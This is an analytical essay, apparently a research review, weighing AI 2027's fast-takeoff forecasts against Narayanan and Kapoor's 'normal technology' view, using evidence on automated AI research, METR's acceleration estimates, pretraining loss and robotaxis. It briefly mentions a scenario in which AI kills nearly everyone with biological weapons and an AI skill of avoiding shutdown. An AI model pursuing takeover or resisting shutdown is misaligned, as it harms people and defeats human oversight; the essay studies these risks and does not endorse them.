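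In August 2026 the group slowed its forecast of takeoff a little more, because it had forgotten that a company has to retrain its models before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Halstead then added a 25% chance that unforeseen delays would make the first part of takeoff last at least six months. But Lifland moved his own estimate toward a faster takeoff, because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and manufacturing. Such AI would ease the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett rely on, but only as fast as factories can produce the new chips.

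### What the critics concede

Narayanan and Kapoor have never relied on these objections, because they think the decisive obstacles lie outside the AI system. Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still thought the field was "nowhere close" to self-improvement and had found more unsolved research problems than they expected. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year. He called self-improvement achievable in the lab, but said the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work. He compared this to automated tuning methods that have existed for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands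 of people around the world who contribute ideas to AI.

Narayanan expects AI to improve greatly at what a computer can check, such as a model's speed and efficiency, but doubts that this will extend to creativity, which nobody knows how to test. The forecasters' superhuman AI researcher falls between the two, since it has to match the best individual researcher but not the whole field. The forecasters also allowed for a similar doubt by giving a 30% chance that a superhuman coder would be missing a scientific idea. In their model, people would need five years to find that idea on their own, but only about six months with help from superhuman coders. Narayanan would presumably reply that faster coding does little to solve a problem when nobody can check the solution automatically.

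His team is testing this directly. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published, so the agents cannot look up the answer. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, judge the agents' work.

Some of the critics' own statements make it harder for them to treat self-improvement as a side issue. In the debate on Bankless, Narayanan argued that in fields such as law and medicine, even an army of AIs could be only slightly more efficient than people. He made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem". He said this in passing, but it fits his earlier comment on the Undark podcast that AI research is among the easiest things to automate.

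This is a large concession. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor usually cite, such as regulation and the social harm of experimenting on people, are not computational, so they would not apply to AI research, the one field where the forecasters' scenario requires rapid progress. Only Erdil and Barnett's version of the bottleneck argument would still apply, because a shortage of computers can slow work on even a purely computational problem. And if Narayanan now thinks that research also requires a creativity that AI lacks, he is relying on a claim about AI's capabilities, which the normal-technology view was supposed not to need.

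The remark does not commit him to the rest of the scenario, since an AI that is brilliant at AI research may still have to learn medicine or politics slowly, through experience in the world. But he has conceded much of the claim that automated AI research would compound, so he would have to rely on this objection to a later step in the scenario.

The second statement is the footnote in which Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with their argument, because they can believe that outside obstacles would hold and still admit that self-improvement would make them less sure. But if the obstacles were as independent of AI's abilities as the guide maintains, self-improvement should hardly affect their confidence. The footnote is thus an exception to their own rule that a breakthrough should not make anyone more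 sceptical of their view.

The exception is important because the critics also expect that, if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale rather than slightly. Self-improvement would therefore raise the chance that their whole framework fails, including their advice to worry less about how fast AI develops. Even someone who thinks the critics are probably right would then be sensible to watch the AI companies' research closely, as the forecasters recommend.

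The footnote also means that their view could be tested soon by results from inside a laboratory, although they have not said what result would count. Automated tuning clearly should not count, and replacing the whole research community would happen too late to serve as a warning. A reasonable threshold would be sustained acceleration at one company, with each round of improvements arriving sooner than the last while the company's chip supply grew no faster than before.

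## What the AI companies' own research speed shows

In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published figures about their own research, so outsiders can begin to look for signs that the research compounds. The figures measure three things that people often confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each researcher, and how fast the models improve.

A company can hand all its coding to AI and still improve its models no faster if a shortage of chips or good ideas was holding it back. Its researchers can each run twice as many experiments and learn little more if the extra ones are less promising. Only the pace of improvement can show whether research compounds. Compounding means that the pace keeps rising, so a single move from one steady pace to a faster one is not enough to show it.

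### The share of code that AI writes

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Google later put the share at 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

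People also remained involved in most of the work. Only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to change the shared code, were fully autonomous. Huxiu explains that this meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction. That percentage is a poor measure of how much time AI saved, because a request that needed three short replies from a researcher counts the same as one where the researcher rewrote half the code.

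A normal-technology critic would find this familiar, since both sides had already agreed in Asterisk that automating one part of a job makes another part the bottleneck. A forecaster could reply that the AI Futures Model projects only modest speed-ups until AI can do nearly all the coding, and that a lab where seven in eight changes need a person has not reached that point. Both replies are inferences from the two sides' earlier writing, not published responses to Google.

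In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than before, for instance if it only offsets the growing difficulty of research.

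Kavukcuoglu's lab had also released four models in seven weeks by then, so something may have changed since October. But if Google reorganized and reallocated compute before the Gemini 4 models, that could have sped up releases without any help from AI. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted an anonymous engineer who said that Google usually responds to poor performance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it includes measurements.

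### How much each researcher gets done

Anthropic published figures on its code output on 4 June 2026, in a post by Marina Favaro and the company's cofounder Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2021 to 2025 instead.

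The two figures are only roughly consistent. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code as engineers used to produce, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before. Either Claude's share was nearer 90% or the two counts covered different code. In any case, eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because some of the extra code may be tests, small tools that nobody would have bothered to build before, or programs longer than they need to be.

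The post also included two tests of research skill. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The gain is large, but the task has a clear goal and an automatic score, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to excel at problems of that kind.

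The other test measured judgement. Anthropic took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed a model the session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model then judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

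A score of 50% on this test does not mean the AI is as good as the researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake. A Claude judge may also prefer ideas that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either score alone, since these biases probably affected both models.

Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than Kavukcuoglu later did. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company meant AI systems designing and building their successors with little human input, and Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. Toner, Beers and colleagues wrote in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as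 a mundane extension of existing tools. An engineer shipping eight times as much code is consistent with both views, so output figures cannot show how close Anthropic was to recursive self-improvement.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argued in spring 2026 that AI was clearly helping researchers get more done, but he doubted that this had sped up progress much.

### How fast the models improve

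The most widely used measure of pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but this one came about two months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. These two scores are consistent with the start of an acceleration, but they are too few to establish a new trend.

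The index had sped up once before, around 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. This speed-up had little to do with AI doing research, which shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress without any feedback loop. Anyone who attributes a later speed-up to AI doing research has to rule out a new training method as the cause.

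METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt to do so. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased models. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous year and a half.

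A forum user later had Claude redraw METR's graph, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data fit fairly well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration. The table combines this finding with METR's estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
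|---|---|
| METR's main estimate (95% interval) | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

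This assessment was the forecasters' main reason for moving their forecast of the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They reckoned that Anthropic is ahead of their scenario, but that depends on which row of the table is right. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. AI 2027 attributes half of progress to better algorithms, so AI would be making algorithmic research about 2.6 times faster, well above the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 but below its 4 for March 2027. If the pace has risen only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives about 1.6, which would put Anthropic behind the scenario.

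A short post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation for the whole speed-up. It attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025 and has looked steady since. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic scaled up the same kind of training a year later.

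This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, and it needs no new mechanism. METR had seen far more data when it credited AI with most of the current acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. If late reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's pace should stay about the same in 2027, but if AI is the cause, the pace should rise again as the models improve.

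In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him much more inclined to expect fully automated AI research soon, because AI was already helping more than he had expected. They made him only moderately more inclined to expect that an intelligence explosion would follow. For an explosion, better models have to supply enough extra research labour to produce the next improvement sooner, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The Anthropic data show one increase in pace, and at least one more would be needed to show that each increase helps cause the next.

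Narayanan and Kapoor could accept even the doubling, because METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks and Narayanan said in a July keynote that he expected AI to improve greatly at whatever a computer can check. This is an inference from the keynote, which he gave months before METR's assessment. That reading would be harder to sustain if the pace doubled again, because the critics' footnote counts self-improvement as evidence against their view.

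Companies also may not announce the moment themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among *e*^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely tokens.

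OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI developers adopt the measure for shared safety standards. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The approximate values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column shows them converted in the same way.

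| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

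Much of the factor of seven comes from comparing a very good year with a period when the measure barely changed. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about as much as the first line falls in more than three years. There was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

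That makes catching up a plausible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied its accumulated ideas and computing power in quick succession. gw does not insist that this is true but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". It is a good one because it explains both the standstill and the sudden fall without any contribution from AI.

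The graph may also exaggerate the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, which would exaggerate the standstill.

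Mowshowitz still concluded that the figures should increase confidence that AI progress is accelerating. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" without interpreting the figures. A forecaster could reasonably see the fall as early evidence of AI-assisted research, though no published response makes that argument. Nor has a normal-technology critic published a reply, which would presumably be that predicting code is even further from real work than a benchmark is.

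The other measures would give the critic some support. Neither the Epoch index nor the capability index that METR uses alongside time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows a bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December METR suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better does not always score higher. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note.

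Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve on 4 December, but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much loss misses for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores. If that holds for OpenAI too, a sevenfold change in how fast its loss falls could accompany a much smaller change in overall progress.

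### Choosing the right experiment

None of these records isolates research taste, the ability whose progress Lifland had most wanted measured. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a study that does. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, which separates taste from coding skill. They also recruited 24 human experts for comparison.

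Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, so it could get equally far with about 43% as much. The best attempt is a demanding standard, since a typical expert would presumably do worse. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model ten months earlier would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts.

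A forecaster would see this as an answer to the argument about scarce chips. If Erdil and Barnett are right that computing power limits research, then an AI that needs less than half as much of it per finding directly relaxes that limit. *TasteVal* tests how well an AI investigates a question that somebody else has chosen. Narayanan, who doubts that AI's gains on checkable problems extend to creativity, would probably reply that choosing the question may be the more creative part. Both responses are inferences.

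The comparison may also overstate the AI's ability, because the recruited experts were presumably new to the tasks, whereas researchers at an AI company have often worked on a problem for months. Training on similar tasks could also account for part of the models' rapid gains. Even so, the eight tasks show a consistent trend that supports the forecasters, and they are better evidence about taste than the informal polls the forecasters originally relied on.

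### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many leading AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Nine days later, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics was conceivable in pretraining as soon as 2027.

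The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but mathematics lacks the main bottleneck in AI research, which is the need for expensive experiments. An AI can try thousands of proofs and have a computer check each one cheaply, while a new way of training large models may need a costly experiment before anyone knows whether it works. Patel's forecast therefore depends on AI becoming good at choosing experiments, and *TasteVal* supports the forecast more directly than the comparison with mathematics does.

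Erdil still expected a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November. The argument he made with Barnett about chips would explain the long wait, though this link is an inference. Yet he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Two years earlier, Narayanan had put the chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1%, far below Erdil's estimate, even though Erdil is a prominent sceptic of rapid takeoff.

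## Whether AI must learn from slow contact with the world

An AI that does AI research better than any person would at first be good mainly at that. In AI 2027, it then has about three years to learn how to redesign factories, advise governments and, in the race ending, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is what they call a speed limit on learning most such skills, because AI can learn them only through practice in the real world, which more computers do little to speed up.

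### Two decades of self-driving

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the two critics compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules and was better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data that engineers used to improve the software again.

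Mistakes are more dangerous in driving than in games. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, so its makers could run the loop as fast as their computers allowed. A self-driving car company that put a hundred times as many cars on the road after every improvement would risk killing people whenever an improvement turned out to be a mistake. Safety therefore limits how much larger each deployment can be than the last.

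As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company starts with 10,000 test miles and can safely triple the distance each round. If the rarest important situations appear only in a round of 100 million miles, the company must triple its distance about 8.4 times to meet them. At six months for each round of driving, fixing and testing, that takes a little over four years, however many chips the company owns.

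Self-driving companies that hurried did worse. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Alphabet's Waymo and had a worse safety record, then lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped companies succeed in this industry, though they compare only four.

The argument also covers tasks where mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk published in April 2025, Narayanan discussed agents that book travel with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra said that developers have to wait for an agent to run into enough failures, and that customers may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Narayanan agreed, and added that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a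 rule for each, but often has to learn them inside organizations as they do real work. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy concerns make it reluctant to share the rest, so this slow learning may have to be repeated in each industry or even each company.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits where AI has to discover new knowledge. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a country cannot try ten tax systems at once. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

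The words "should not" make the limit partly a choice, and that part binds only those who accept it. The governments in AI 2027 do not accept it, as their special economic zones show. Cotra pointed out that regulation and public reluctance do not restrain harmful uses, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt a technology. Attackers do not need anyone's permission, but they still need time to find out whether a weapon works.

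### Strong AGI in the laboratory

In the joint Asterisk essay, the critics go further and describe strong AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". They conclude that nobody will develop it in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models.

Whether an AI can do a job depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. The same model might run payroll well at a firm with written rules but badly at one where the rules exist only in a clerk's memory. Narayanan gave Cotra the harder example of running a successful company. Success means having an advantage over competitors, and an AI that they can all use doesn't give any of them an advantage.

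This does not rule out building strong AGI in a laboratory. Whether a ship is seaworthy depends on the sea, but shipyards can build seaworthy ships on land because shipbuilders know enough about waves. The critics also need to show that laboratories lack the knowledge of workplaces that AI needs. And the joint essay defines strong AGI partly as the ability to learn and adapt as well as top humans. A good new employee picks up a firm's unwritten rules within months. An AI that could do the same when it left the laboratory would arguably already meet the definition, and would need months in each workplace instead of decades.

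The critics doubt that one breakthrough will produce a general ability to learn. They note that language models can already learn from a few examples in a conversation, but only for a limited set of tasks, and they suggest that no single algorithm may learn efficiently in every setting. The critics usually argue about institutions, but this argument is about what AI can become, which is much closer to the forecasters' own subject.

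### Teenagers and data efficiency

In the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive within months, even with occasional practice, and some drive tolerably well after ten to twenty hours. If AI needs far longer, he argued, the reason is probably its low data efficiency, meaning that it learns too little from each hour of experience. He saw no justification for assuming that AI will stay at its current efficiency or stop at the human level. Data efficiency also varies by orders of magnitude among humans, so there is no single human level. The forecasters therefore treat data efficiency as a number to estimate.

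The obvious objection is that teenagers have already learned much of what they need before they start driving. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for more than 80,000 hours, some 4,000 times the twenty hours of driving practice, and has spent them learning how objects move and what other people are about to do. Evolution had also prepared the brain for much of this learning.

Those 80,000 hours of earlier experience make the comparison less impressive, but they also support Alexander's argument, because hardly any of them were driving practice. If broad experience can reduce the practice a person needs to twenty hours, broad training on text, video and simulations might do the same for AI. Evolution can't have supplied much detailed knowledge either, since the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of data. It more likely supplied a good way of learning, which researchers could in principle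 find on computers. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, so the example shows that such efficient learning is possible but gives little idea of when AI will have it.

Greater efficiency also shortens the loop less than proportionally. If the car company in the invented example had an AI that learned a hundred times as much from each mile, it would need a round of 1 million miles instead of 100 million. The company would still be 4.2 triplings away from that, so a hundredfold gain would only halve the wait. A ten-thousandfold gain would remove it. Alexander's argument therefore depends on a very large gain, though the gap in learning efficiency between teenagers and self-driving cars may well be that large.

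His reply also leaves out the time it takes to prove that a system is safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its software is no worse, even if the software learned to drive in twenty hours. Regulators could accept weaker evidence, such as a comparison of minor crashes. They let teenagers drive after a short test, but a software flaw affects a whole fleet rather than one car. This delay is largely absent from AI 2027 because its governments are racing each other and do not wait for such proof.

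Alexander expects AI to learn about society the way it learns about anything else. When he wrote, ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asked how data-efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from them. Two studies from November 2026 give an idea of what such conversations contain. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT.

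On average, these scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Each follow-up could in principle teach a model what an expert wanted. But over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing tasks, and a conversation about a draft paper seldom records whether the next experiment worked. Such conversations are probably a better source of expert judgement than of new facts about the world.

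### From digital practice to other work

The dispute has since moved to whether skills that AI learns on computers carry over to messier work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson expects them to. He argues that an AI that quickly learned law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning, and might then need only a small sample of real-world tasks. In Cotra's earlier rough numbers, an AI might need 10 million real examples to become a lawyer, which hardly anyone could supply. Ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce that to 10,000, which a few large law firms could perhaps provide.

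Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that no learning method can use data that does not exist. Much expertise is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Reed thinks AI research also depends on such expertise, for instance in running huge computing clusters. If he is right, the need to learn slowly from the real world already limits a step that Narayanan had called purely computational.

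AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, which suggests that they cannot yet rely on transfer alone. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several of them, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back and that going too fast would "just produce slop". But the companies spend tens of billions on computing power, so they could afford to buy much more data, and Davidson thinks the market will find a way to supply it.

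GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where it usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester, are good evidence that AI can learn efficiently during use. AI clearly doesn't have to learn less efficiently than people at every task, and models can learn from a few examples on more kinds of task than they could in early 2025. However, a wrong move in a puzzle does almost no harm, and the game responds at once. The model also keeps what it learns only in its notes and working memory, unless its developer later trains it on the record of its play. A worker who learns a job over several years gets slower feedback and has to remember the lessons for longer.

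### What would change their minds

Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would help show which of them was right. Cotra proposed most of the observations, and Narayanan described how he would react. The table compares his answers with the evidence up to December 2026.

| Observation | Narayanan in April 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Training on games carries over to open-ended tasks, or simulations become truly convincing | Very much a point against the speed limit | Mixed: AI masters unfamiliar puzzle games, but companies still buy expert data |
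| Developers build a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or planning a wedding | The most convincing kind of experiment | Not for driving, though an agent got a simple app through Apple's review |
| An agent shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if it is slow and expensive | "Super convincing" | Not shown: the App Store agent cost about $1,000 and still made up a phone number |
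| By 2026, a general assistant sends emails and books flights well enough that people want to use it | A big shift | Close: GPT-6 Astra makes appointments online, but its reliability is unclear |
| AI companies defer to AI broadly, letting it lead teams, buy things and move large sums | Would substantially change his views | Partly: AI writes most of their code, but at Google DeepMind people still steer most changes |

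Narayanan added that if all the barriers to useful agents fell within a year or two, even for one application, it would significantly change his evaluation. Coding comes closest, and in 2026 he accepted that agents can work on some software projects for very long periods with little help. His theory allows for this because programmers can test code before anyone relies on it. He had told Cotra that where agents succeed depends largely on how serious their errors would be. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, was already more useful than a shopping agent because it did not take consequential actions in the real world.

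Cotra thought the clearest evidence would be how well training on easily collected data transfers to difficult tasks, including making money and avoiding shutdown. She had found no good way to measure this, because outsiders don't know what a model has already seen in training. Narayanan suggested testing whether an AI could learn an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Both agreed that the AI should have to reach human fluency, which an earlier study had not required.

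Cotra hoped that AI would need huge amounts of data for every job, because dangers would then appear first in small forms and people could respond. AI companies' data purchases are mildly reassuring in this respect. But she also suspected that AI lacked only one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes, and that its reliability could improve suddenly once it had them. Narayanan thought slow improvement more likely but accepted that it wasn't logically necessary. His concession means that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show how long one technology took but don't set a minimum for others.

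### Robotaxis in 2026

Self-driving cars, the critics' main example, spread quickly in 2026. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by early September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If an average ride lasts fifteen minutes, the cars drive more than 12,000 hours a day, equal to twenty hours of practice for each of 600 teenagers.

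Waymo still expands in stages. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reported that California's regulator approved a large expansion in August. In San Diego, the company began admitting people from a waiting list at the start of September, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could hail a car. Two weeks later, San Diego was one of five areas that together gained nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

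This history fits the critics' account of how a dangerous skill develops, including the need for regulators and cautious trials. But Waymo does not have to repeat the whole slow process. Every teenager has to learn to drive, but Waymo can copy its software to a new car and adapt it to a new city. If other skills are similar, AI might take years to become a dependable accountant in its first few firms and then spread to thousands within months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that unwritten rules differ more between firms than roads do between cities.

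Waymo also has problems of cost and demand that better learning would not solve. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

### Experiments as the bottleneck in science

Scientific research is one test of whether progress slows where AI has to wait for results from the physical world. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts mathematics, where AI has solved open problems, with biology and chemistry, where it has changed much less. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but researchers have to make a newly designed protein and test it in a living system.

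In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a survey for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% had a smaller one.

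AI's output also takes time to check. Of the scientists who saved time, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI's work, and 46% spent more than a quarter. This share was highest in health and life sciences, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. In those fields, checking often means running the experiment.

The survey weakly supports the critics' view of where research now slows down. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and METR's first trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Fewer than half of the scientists reported that their bottleneck had moved to a later stage. Nobody measured how good the untested hypotheses were, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing.

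Laboratory robots could speed up some of this work. But James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that the robots are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and animal experiments are much harder to automate. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that AI will have to wait for some experiments to finish. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to identify.

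The forecasters can accept such delays because their scenario depends on robots, factories and weapons, which engineers can test much faster than a treatment for a slow disease. It does not require a cure for ageing by 2030. AI could also reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in computer-based AI research. Codreanu expects AI to help scientists decide which hypotheses to test. Each experiment would still take as long as the cells take to grow.

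## Whether superintelligence is a coherent and reachable goal

Learning faster helps an AI only on tasks that leave room for improvement. If people already do most important tasks about as well as they can be done, an AI that mastered all of them would be a cheap and tireless expert, but it would not far surpass human experts the way Agent-5 does in AI 2027. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

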